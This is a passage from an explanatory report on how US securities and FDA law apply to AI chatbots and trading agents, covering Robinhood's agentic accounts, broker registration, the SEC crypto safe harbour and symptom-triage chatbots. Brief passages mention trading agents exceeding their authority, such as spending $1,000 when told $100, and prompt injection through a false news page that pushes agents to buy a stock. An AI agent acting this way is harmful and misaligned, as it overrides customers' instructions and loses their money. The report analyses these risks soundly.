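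A ruling that a chatbot is an investment adviser would do little for a customer who had already lost money. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act, but can cancel the contract and recover what they paid. A user who had paid for a year of ChatGPT Plus would get back $240, however much she lost on her shares. She might have other claims under state law. Registration would mostly help customers before they lost money, through inspections and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

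### The same service from a registered adviser

The SEC has never treated the use of software as a reason to exempt an adviser from registration. Robo-advisers, which use algorithms to choose and manage portfolios, have registered for well over a decade. A typical one asks a new client about her age, savings and tolerance for losses, invests her money in a mix of cheap funds, and trades to keep the mix steady. It has discretion over her account, so it could hardly claim to be a publisher.

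A 2022 case illustrates how clients can benefit when a firm is regulated as an adviser. Three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab ran a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab lent out at a profit. The SEC found that the firms had not properly disclosed this, and they agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. An AI company might take money from a fund manager to favour that manager's products. If the company is not an adviser, the Investment Advisers Act gives no regulator a routine right to inspect its records for such payments.

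Registered firms that adopt newer AI keep all their existing duties. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, warns that firms using AI agents without meaningful human oversight run significant risks under current rules, and recommends new internal policies, training and monitoring.

A saver can use the same AI company's models through an adviser or directly. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with LPL Financial, which supplies tools to tens of thousands of registered advisers and institutions with about 8 million customers between them. If one of those advisers relies on an AI system that recommends an unsuitable fund, she has to answer for the recommendation, but a saver who asks a chatbot directly has no adviser to hold responsible.

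She may not be able to find a human adviser, either. A McKinsey consultant quoted by Fortune expects a shortage, as fewer people enter the profession and those who stay concentrate on the wealthiest clients. He sees an opening for AI services from firms like the broker Robinhood among people who make $100,000 to $1 million, a group that leaves out most Americans.

### Robinhood's complaint

Daniel Gallagher, Robinhood's chief legal officer and a former SEC commissioner, complained in May 2026 that AI companies can provide personalised investment advice without the strict supervision that brokers and registered advisers face (Nawrocki, 2026, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users*). He was speaking at the annual conference of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that supervises American brokers, and said that sending investors to third parties for advice is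 "not good policy".

Gallagher's description of the law's effect is fair, but his employer, Robinhood, would gain from a change. Robinhood offers portfolio management through a subsidiary registered with the SEC (Robinhood, 2026), so it pays compliance costs that OpenAI avoids. It is also a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the trading agents it launched in September run on their models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Robinhood had also opened its platform to outside agents around the time Gallagher spoke, so it was helping to send investors to the third parties he was worried about.

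As with the British firms' call for a level playing field, Congress or the SEC could respond by relaxing brokers' duties instead of making AI companies register. Only registration would give ChatGPT's users more protection, but Robinhood might be just as happy with looser duties.

### What SEC officials have said

Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has repeatedly raised the issue without resolving it. In December 2025 remarks summarised by the law firm Proskauer, his open questions included whether an AI agent's output would be marketing or investment advice, and when an AI system might itself need to register.

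Daly returned to the subject on 3 February 2026, when he expressed interest in letting investors question an AI model about a fund instead of reading its long legal documents. He asked whether such a model would "require registration as an investment adviser" and how the SEC would supervise it, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. This case is simpler than ChatGPT's because the fund's manager would normally be a registered adviser already and could take responsibility for the model. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Daly also said worries about liability were slowing the adoption of AI but "should not be insurmountable".

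In June seven House Democrats, including Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as an adviser, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. Their letter was mainly about agents that trade. They wrote that AI firms had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", and asked for answers by 31 July.

The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), an October guide for advisers, reports that Daly told them not to wait for guidance before dealing with AI. This is reasonable for a registered firm, which already knows its duties, but it doesn't help an AI company that wants to know whether it has any. Such a company could ask the SEC for a no-action letter, in which staff say they would not recommend enforcement on a given set of facts, but it might choose not to if it expects an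 unfavorable answer.

### Free speech and the licensing of advice

Any attempt to make chatbot companies register would raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment, because giving advice consists of speaking or writing, and American courts are suspicious of laws that require a government licence to speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

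Three justices in *Lowe* thought the Act did cover Lowe's newsletters, but that applying it to them would violate the First Amendment. In their view, the government may license someone who takes on a client's affairs and exercises judgement for her based on her circumstances, but not someone who speaks to the public at large. Lower courts built on this idea and gave "professional speech" weaker protection than other speech.

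In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required in pregnancy centres opposed to abortion, the Supreme Court rejected "professional speech" as a separate category. It held that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it comes from a professional. The Court kept an exception for rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, such as the duty of doctors to inform patients before an operation, which it treated as part of regulating the operation.

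The Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that banned therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Although her therapy consisted only of talking, the lower courts treated it as conduct and upheld the law. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on her viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

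An AI company could use *Chiles* to argue that investment advice is only speech. The argument has some force, since ChatGPT's finance feature cannot trade and its advice is therefore not incidental to any other conduct. But *Chiles* was about what a licensed professional may say, and Colorado had allowed counsellors to take only one side, whereas the Advisers Act applies equally to advice to buy and advice to sell. The SEC could also argue that it regulates a relationship in which a client shares her financial details and relies on the recipient's judgement. A registration rule limited to personalised advice would probably survive, but one that covered every chatbot comment on a share price probably wouldn't, because it would cover the equivalent of Lowe's newsletters.

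Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that gave customers signals for trading currency futures. The seller urged customers to follow the signals without thinking, and the court held that signals used in that mechanical way were not protected speech. ChatGPT explains its reasons and leaves the choice to the user, so its output has a stronger claim to protection than a bare instruction to buy.

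Compulsory disclaimers also carry some legal risk. In 2018 the Supreme Court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to announce that they were unlicensed, because the state had not shown a need for the notices and they were burdensome. A regulator that wanted every chatbot to state that it is not a registered adviser would need evidence that users are confused. British surveys have found such confusion, and an American regulator could commission its own.

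### Punishing false claims without a licensing rule

The government has much more freedom to punish false advertising, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

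The FTC only had to compare DoNotPay's advertising with what the company knew. It did not have to decide whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, which is a matter for the states. The SEC brought similar cases in 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. These penalties are small, but regulators can use this approach against any company, registered or not, and it avoids most free-speech arguments because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

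The FTC's power to punish false claims works less well against a company that is careful about what it promises. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". Its launch post does make one claim about quality, that the default model at the time scored 79 out of 100 on a personal finance test OpenAI built with more than 50 finance professionals. The FTC could check whether that is true. But the score doesn't show how a human adviser would have done on the same questions, or how often a wrong answer would have cost a user money, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. If ChatGPT told the subscriber with the credit card debt to sell the wrong shares, the FTC would have no false claim to punish.

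## AI agents that trade in customers' brokerage accounts

ChatGPT's finance feature can suggest that a user sell some shares, but it can't place the order. Since 27 May 2026, customers of Robinhood, a registered broker, have been able to connect ChatGPT, Claude or another outside AI agent to an account and let it trade. The companies that make these agents generally aren't registered as brokers, although their software may decide what to buy.

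### How an agent gets into an account

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes the setup:

1. The customer, who must already have an ordinary Robinhood investing account, chooses an AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.
2. She links it to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services.
3. When she logs in to confirm the link, Robinhood prompts her to open a separate "Agentic" account.
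4. She moves money into that account.
5. She tells the agent what to do in ordinary language.

The agent can then see the holdings, balances and past orders in all her Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in the Agentic one. If she has $50,000 with Robinhood and moves $1,000 across, the agent can lose at most $1,000 by buying the wrong shares, but some options strategies can lose more than the original stake. The separate account does little for her privacy, because the agent can still see her other accounts.

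Robinhood's sample instructions differ in how much they leave to the agent. One is to buy $100 of a certain stock whenever its price drops 2 percent in a day, so the customer has made every decision in advance. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent chooses those companies, so in practice it has discretion. Robinhood treats the account as self-directed in both cases.

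The customer can review each order or let the agent trade without asking. By October, Robinhood had approvals on by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. An earlier Robinhood AI assistant could fill in an order, but the customer had to tap a button to submit it. On the five-level scale of autonomy, a customer using that assistant was an approver, while a customer who switches off approvals for the agent is an observer.

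At launch, the agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood soon added options. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 Agentic accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. Most of the Agentic account holders were experimenting. Some used their agents mainly for research, and others had several agents compete to see which did best.

In late September Robinhood launched its own agents for all its customers, so they no longer needed the technical skill to connect one. Roberts reported that by then over 150,000 customers had Agentic accounts and that agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is about 200 a day for each of those customers, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades.

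Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading firms and exchanges pay it for customers' orders. It gains when agents trade often, whether or not the customers profit. There is little public evidence so far on how the customers have fared. Robinhood could supply some by comparing returns on Agentic accounts with returns on the same customers' other accounts.

### Who takes responsibility

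Robinhood's terms put nearly all the responsibility on the customer. Under them, every investment decision counts as hers, even when an agent makes it without her confirmation, and she bears any loss. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

A customer can disconnect an agent with one tap, and Robinhood's support staff can compare her instructions with what the agent did, according to Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The comparison could show that an agent told to spend $100 had spent $1,000. But under the terms, the customer would still bear the loss, because Robinhood had carried out the order it received.

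The version of Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested its agent before release suggests that the company accepts only a little more responsibility for its own agent than for agents supplied by others. The terms for customers may differ.

| | Outside agent | Robinhood's own agent (employee test terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | A company or person the customer chooses | Robinhood, using another company's model |
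| Whose decisions the trades are | The customer's | The user's |
| Oversight | Robinhood disclaims any | Robinhood logs all interactions, partly for compliance, but does not vouch for the output |
| Use of the customer's data | The AI company's terms apply | Robinhood's contract bars the model's maker from training on it |
| Trading losses | The customer bears them | The user bears them |

In the test agreement, Robinhood calls the agent a "first-party experience" and says that Robinhood provides the tools and interface, while the model, which Anthropic supplied for the test, generates the output. Robinhood says this output is neither advice nor a recommendation. The agent can run automated tasks as often as every minute. Switching it off does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received.

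The employees also had to accept that an agent trading unattended might leave them without market data or disclosures, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". Robinhood may not be able to enforce such a term, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs brokers, voids any contract term in which a customer waives compliance with the Act. Robinhood therefore keeps its legal duties despite its terms, which matter most where the law imposes no duty.

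Market manipulation is also a problem because the offence usually requires intent. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, point out that when an autonomous agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is unclear who, if anyone, has that intent. Robinhood's test agreement makes the user responsible for manipulative trading by the agent even if she did not intend it. That settles responsibility between her and Robinhood, but a prosecutor would still need to prove what she intended.

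### What makes someone a broker

The Exchange Act defines a broker as a person in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Brokers must register with the SEC unless an exemption applies. The Act doesn't define "effecting", so courts and the SEC look for typical signs of broker activity.

In *SEC v. Hansen* (1984), a federal court in New York listed several signs that someone is acting as a broker, including earning commissions, taking part in negotiations, advising on the merits of an investment, and actively looking for investors. The SEC has long regarded transaction-based pay as a "hallmark" of a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). In a February letter to the SEC about crypto wallets, SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association,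 also pointed to choosing where orders go and claiming to offer the "best price".

A company can show some of these signs without being a broker. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that the crypto company Coinbase acted as an unregistered broker through its Wallet app. The app helped users find prices and trade, and Coinbase took a 1 percent fee, but users kept control of their assets and transactions. A company whose agent chooses the trades would find it harder to use that defence.

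When an agent trades at Robinhood, up to four parties might count as the broker. Robinhood plainly does, since it takes orders, sends them to the market and earns money from them. The user normally doesn't, because she is trading for herself. If she let her agent trade for her friends and took a cut of each trade, she might need to register as a broker too.

It is less clear whether the company that builds the agent has to register as a broker. Suppose it charges $20 a month for an agent that picks shares and sends the orders to Robinhood. The company acts on other people's accounts, but it never holds their money, Robinhood carries out the trades, and the fee is the same however often the agent trades. That looks more like an investment adviser with discretion over clients' accounts, who also sends orders to a broker but doesn't normally have to register as a broker. If the company charged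 0.5 percent of every trade instead, or if Robinhood paid it for each order, it would have a much weaker case for staying unregistered.

A company that only makes the underlying model is further from meeting the definition, because it may not know that a customer is using the model to trade. With ChatGPT and Claude, though, the same company makes both the model and the agent. Some AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn more from a busier trading agent. This is only loosely like a commission, because customers pay the same rate for uses unrelated to trading.

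The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled how the broker definition applies to firms that license or enable autonomous trading systems for retail users. They think the SEC may decide who the adviser is case by case, through enforcement that could take years to litigate.

### Why a self-directed order carries fewer duties

Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or an investment strategy. The broker must understand the investment and have a reasonable basis for thinking it suits her finances and aims. If she chooses a share without a recommendation, the broker has no such duty, but it must still seek a good price for her, keep records and watch for manipulation.

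This division makes sense for human customers. Brokers could not offer cheap online trading if they had to check every order for suitability, and many customers would resent having to justify their choices.

The distinction between recommended and self-directed trades works less well when an agent makes the choice. Suppose a retired customer with $30,000 in savings puts $20,000 into one small biotech company. Robinhood would have to show that the recommendation was reasonable if one of its employees had suggested the company, but not if she had read about it in a newspaper. If Claude picks the company and places the order, Robinhood receives the order as her own decision, although she may never have heard of the company.

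According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and sees a customer who relies on one as being in much the same position as someone who asks the internet or a friend. That argument is fairly persuasive for outside agents, which customers find and connect themselves, but less so for Robinhood's own agents. Robinhood selects the models that customers can choose from, supplies the tools, and profits from the trades. In the version that employees tested, the agent also stored the user's holdings in memory to personalise what it did.

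The SEC and FINRA decide whether a broker has made a recommendation largely by asking whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. An agent that studies a customer's holdings, picks a share and asks her to approve the purchase seems to meet both tests. Robinhood could reply that the agent is only carrying out her strategy. That is true if she told it to buy a certain share after every 2 percent fall, but hardly true if she asked it to find promising companies.

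Robinhood's registered advisory subsidiary already sells a regulated, automated version of this service, which had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April 2026, The Information reports. A customer who wants software to choose her investments can therefore pay a small percentage fee for an adviser that owes her fiduciary duties, or use an agent and take responsibility herself. This fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage well, though Robinhood may have had other reasons to launch the agents, which can follow strategies that a standard portfolio service wouldn't offer.

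### The SEC staff's safe harbour for crypto interfaces

The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) describes in some detail what trading software may do without a broker's registration, but only for crypto. The statement, which the staff of the Division of Trading and Markets published on 13 April 2026, sets out a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which a regulator will not treat conduct as a breach.

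The statement covers only crypto asset securities, which are securities recorded on a blockchain or similar digital ledger, including tokenised shares (digital versions of ordinary shares). WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) also stresses this limit. The statement therefore does not protect an agent that trades ordinary shares or options at Robinhood.

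The software is an interface between a user and a blockchain. The user's wallet is self-custodial, so the interface's provider has no access to the private key that authorises her transactions. She decides what to buy, how much, and at what price. The interface turns her choices into code, and she signs the transaction with her key.

The provider may charge the customer a flat fee or a percentage for each trade. The charge must not depend on which product she buys, where the trade takes place or who is on the other side. At 0.5 percent, for example, she would pay $5 on any $1,000 trade. The provider may not take transaction-related payments from anyone else, so it can't sell its customers' orders to trading firms, as Robinhood does.

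The safe harbour thus permits a type of pay that has usually been a sign of broker status. The law firm Dechert calls this a meaningful but temporary change that lets unregistered companies offer services similar in some respects to those of introducing brokers. Introducing brokers bring in customers, while another firm holds the assets and completes the trades.

The statement will lapse on 13 April 2031 unless the SEC's commissioners act first. They have neither approved nor rejected it, and it has no legal force. The staff have said they won't object to a company that meets every condition, but a court could still find that the company is a broker.

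### Applying the 12 conditions to an agent that picks trades

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that trades tokenised shares. A customer puts $2,000 in a wallet, lets the agent sign transactions, and asks it to find promising technology companies. The agent chooses the companies and trades their tokenised shares without asking her. The start-up charges 0.5 percent of each trade and owns no trading venue.

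| Condition | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Users can change any default trade settings and get educational material | Yes, if the start-up provides both |
| 2. The provider does not solicit specific trades | Arguable here, because the agent never asks; no, if it proposes trades for approval |
| 3. The provider selects one or more default venues | Yes |
| 4. It discloses any venue it owns and connects to it on the same terms as others do | Yes, because it owns none |
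| 5. If the interface shows one route for a trade, users can see any others | Yes, with an extra screen |
| 6. If it shows several, users can sort them by objective factors such as price | Yes, with the same screen |
| 7. It does not comment on routes, for example by calling one the "best price" | Probably, if the start-up can stop the model from doing so |
| 8. The software that prepares trades uses objective parameters, disclosed in advance, that outsiders can verify | No |
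| 9. The interface has no discretion over trades and makes no decisions about them | No |
| 10. The provider charges a fixed, neutral fee that only the user pays | Yes |
| 11. It has procedures for vetting venues and default settings | Yes, if the start-up does the work |
| 12. It discloses its role, fees, conflicts, security and software parameters, and that it is unregistered | Only partly, because it can't fully explain how the model chooses |

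The agent fails condition 9 because its purpose is to decide what to trade. It fails condition 8 because nobody can check in advance how a language model will choose among companies after reading the news. The start-up could meet most of the other conditions with ordinary design work.

The agent may not qualify even if it meets the conditions. If it can sign with the customer's key, her wallet is no longer self-custodial. The staff separately exclude providers that have access to users' funds, make investment recommendations, or take or route orders.

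An approval button would let the customer sign each transaction herself and so keep her key, but the agent would still be recommending shares, which the staff's statement doesn't allow either.

To qualify, the agent would have to stop picking investments. It could still take an instruction such as "buy $100 of this tokenised share if it falls below $50" and prepare the transaction for the customer to sign. But a language model might misread her instruction, which makes condition 8 hard to meet. The safest design might use the model only to fill in a form that she checks, and conventional code for everything after that.

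Condition 10 suits a product in which the user decides how often to trade. When the start-up's software decides instead, a fee that doesn't favor one product over another can still reward the start-up for trading too much. The hypothetical agent meets the condition, but if it made one $2,000 trade every trading day, the start-up would collect $10 a day, or about $2,500 a year, which is more than the customer's entire stake.

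Because the start-up fails the conditions, it has no assurance from the staff, but that does not by itself make it a broker. It would still have a weak case that it is not one, because it shows usual signs of a broker: it takes a percentage of each trade, chooses the investments and controls the customer's key.

### The dispute over the safe harbour

SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026) objected to the statement in June, calling it a major change from the historical interpretation of "broker". SIFMA said it was unclear which combination of activities would now require registration, and asked the SEC to make a formal rule instead, with public comment. It also warned that the SEC's existing surveillance would not cover providers in the safe harbour, so the agency might learn of harm only after it had happened.

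SIFMA's members include registered brokers, which would lose business if unregistered companies could offer a similar service for less, but its point about surveillance is still a good one. The staff suggest that providers keep records but do not require them to tell the SEC that they are relying on the statement, so it may be difficult to tell by 2031 whether the experiment has worked.

The crypto industry takes the opposite view. In a reply to the trading firm Citadel Securities, the Blockchain Association accused it of ignoring the distinction between infrastructure and intermediaries. The association argues that neutral software should not count as a broker merely because people trade through it. This is reasonable for an interface that encodes the user's own instructions, but an agent that picks the trades is not neutral in that sense, so the argument doesn't help its maker. The staff's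 conditions make roughly the same distinction.

If the SEC wrote a similar safe harbour for ordinary shares, it would probably protect agents that follow exact instructions but not those that choose investments. That would help some companies, but it would not define the duties of the others.

### Questions from Congress and a withdrawn rule

On 23 June, seven House Democrats sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had approved agentic trading or given any broker or AI developer relief from the rules. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces her broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. A clear answer on those duties would resolve much of the uncertainty about Robinhood.

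Other questions concerned risks to the market as a whole. If thousands of customers use agents that run on the same few models, the agents may all sell in response to the same news. Suitability checks would not prevent this, because a sale can be reasonable for each customer and still be harmful when many customers sell at once. The Democrats also asked about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material it reads. A false news page might contain hidden instructions to buy a share that the page's author wants to sell.

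The SEC does not appear to have published a reply, by the 31 July deadline or since. The letter's three lead signatories were ranking members of House subcommittees, the most senior members from the minority party, so they could not compel the SEC to answer.

They also urged the SEC to revisit a July 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to look for cases in which their technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. It covered technology ranging from AI models to simpler tools that steer customers' behaviour.

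The SEC had received nearly 100 submissions on the proposal by the end of the comment period in October 2023, mostly from institutions and industry groups that strongly opposed it, Markets Media reported. SIFMA and its asset management arm called the proposal fundamentally flawed and argued that adopting it would be arbitrary and capricious. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, almost a year before Robinhood opened its platform to agents.

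The 2023 proposal could have affected Robinhood's own agents. Robinhood earns more when customers trade more, so it would have had to check whether the agents encouraged needless trading, and correct them if they did. The proposal would not have applied to an AI company that was neither a broker nor an adviser. If OpenAI trained a model to favour certain funds and a customer connected it to her account, the proposal would have given the SEC no new power over OpenAI.

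### FINRA's position

FINRA has so far relied on its existing rules. In December 2025 it added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025). The following month Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that "trade execution agents" were among the types of AI agent that brokers were starting to explore. He warned that agents might exceed their authority and that their reasoning could be hard to audit. He announced no new requirements and said that FINRA's rules continue to apply when brokers use AI in their business. He did not say whether a broker is "using" AI when a customer connects her own agent.

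FINRA's oversight report for 2027 is more specific. It suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access to their systems, with no ability to trade, make payments or change accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). It also suggests that firms keep detailed logs and make clear who can shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

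This is hard to reconcile with a product whose purpose is to let agents trade. FINRA may have meant only agents that work for the broker, such as one that processes paperwork and has no reason to place orders. If so, its suggestions would not cover an outside agent that works for a customer. It is less clear whether they would cover Robinhood's own agents, because those act for customers but Robinhood operates them. The suggestions are not rules, so Robinhood does not have to follow them, though FINRA's examiners could ask it to explain why its controls are adequate.

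FINRA has no comparable power over AI companies that are not members. It could hold brokers responsible for the outside agents they admit, but some brokers would probably respond by closing the connection. Customers might then give an agent their password and have it trade through the ordinary website. They would lose the separate account, and the broker might not know that an agent was trading. FINRA might protect customers better by allowing the connection with conditions, such as a cap on the money an agent can use and a requirement that customers approve trades until they have seen how the agent trades.

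## Chatbots that tell patients how urgent their symptoms are

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and what kind. Nurses in emergency departments do it for people who have already come in, and chatbots now do it for people at home who are wondering whether to go.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman wakes at one in the morning with tightness in her chest. She ate a heavy dinner, so it may be heartburn. She describes the feeling to ChatGPT and asks whether she should go to hospital. The chatbot could tell her to call an ambulance, to see her doctor in the morning, or to take an antacid and go back to bed. Following either of the last two answers could kill her if she is having a heart attack, but an unnecessary trip to an American hospital could cost her thousands of dollars.

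Many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle such questions, cites a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation. Among people who got health information from AI, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms became more common in the evening, when most doctors' offices are closed.

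Two kinds of American law might apply to the chatbot's answer. Federal device law regulates products based on what their makers intend them to do, while state medical practice law regulates people based on what they did and whether they had a licence to do it.

### What a maker intends its product to do

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can consist entirely of software. A product is normally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The maker may then have to register with the FDA, notify the agency before selling the product, follow quality standards and report injuries.

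ChatGPT's ability to write poems and computer code doesn't exempt it from the FDA's medical device rules. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), those rules depend on what software does, whatever platform it runs on. One product can have both device functions and other functions, and the FDA can regulate only the device functions.

The main question is therefore the product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives for it. The label alone doesn't settle this. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a federal regulation, lets officials infer intent from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. They may also consider the company's knowledge that people use the product for something it doesn't advertise. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's guide,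 lists other evidence the FDA may use, including internal documents and claims the company never made in public.

### Advice for doctors and advice for patients

In 2016 Congress took some medical software out of the definition of a device. The exemption has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
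3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The woman with chest pain is not a health professional, so ChatGPT's answer to her can't meet the third or fourth condition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The exemption makes sense for doctors because, unlike most patients, they can compare a recommendation with what they already know and reject it.

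The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental.

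In its revision, the FDA moved its restriction on time-critical software from the third condition to the fourth but kept the same approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency thinks a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Covington also criticises the revision for leaving out tools for consumers. The FDA confirms that such tools are devices, but otherwise mostly refers their makers to its older policies.

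One of those policies is very lenient. The FDA lists software that may count as a device but that it doesn't intend to regulate, because it considers the risk low. The list includes software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a professional. It also includes software that essentially does triage, using a questionnaire about the user's symptoms to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility.

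The result is that some software for doctors gets closer scrutiny than software that does a similar job for patients:

| What the software does | Who gets the answer | The FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Spots possible heart attacks from heart-trace reports and blood tests | Doctor | A device, and a focus of its oversight |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Doctor | A device, and a focus of its oversight |
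| Predicts longer-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doctor | Does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Asks about symptoms and recommends a type of facility | Patient | May be a device, but does not intend to enforce the rules |

This was easier to defend when symptom checkers were fixed questionnaires, because a doctor could read every question in advance and see which answers led to which advice. A chatbot chooses its own questions and can respond to anything a patient types, so the FDA could reasonably decide that it isn't a questionnaire. Under its 2022 policy, the agency also reserves oversight for device functions that could put a patient's safety at risk if they failed, and missing a heart attack would be such a failure. But the FDA says its list is not exhaustive, so a chatbot's maker can argue that its product does the same job as the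 software on the list and should be treated the same way.

The law itself therefore probably has no gap here. If ChatGPT's triage is a device function, the FDA has the power to regulate it and, on one reading of its policy, has announced that it won't. The FDA could reverse this by revising its own guidance, whereas Britain's FCA needs the Treasury to add an activity to the list of those it regulates.

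### The exemption for wellness products

Congress also excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against other wellness products it considers low-risk.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, extends this policy to some sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. The measurements must be solely for wellness, and a figure that looks like one a doctor would use needs supporting evidence. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes the change to a shift in what the agency considers low-risk.

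A product falls outside the wellness policy if it refers to specific diseases, prompts the user to take a specific clinical action or guides treatment. A product within the policy may tell the user that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the user's reading abnormal.

These limits suit a chatbot that gives tips on sleep or exercise, but not one that advises the woman with chest pain. She needs to hear that she may be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. That answer falls outside the wellness policy because it names a disease and prompts a clinical action. If a company trained its chatbot to stay within the policy, it might tell her only that seeing a professional could be helpful, and she might not call an ambulance.

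### Whether "not for diagnosis" settles the matter

The FDA has considered disclaimers in a case about WHOOP's wristband, which has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day. WHOOP argued that this was a wellness feature and not intended for diagnosis. The FDA rejected this argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July. It described blood pressure as "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and held that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh what the company had designed the product to do. As evidence that the disclaimers didn't work, the FDA cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

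The idea of an inherent association is hard to limit. A bathroom scale gives a number that doctors use to diagnose obesity, but it is hardly a diagnostic product. The FDA's point about actual use is stronger, because it depends on evidence of what customers did.

The FDA had not accepted a disclaimer as enough for WHOOP's original product. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature, citing both the new, looser wellness guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling.

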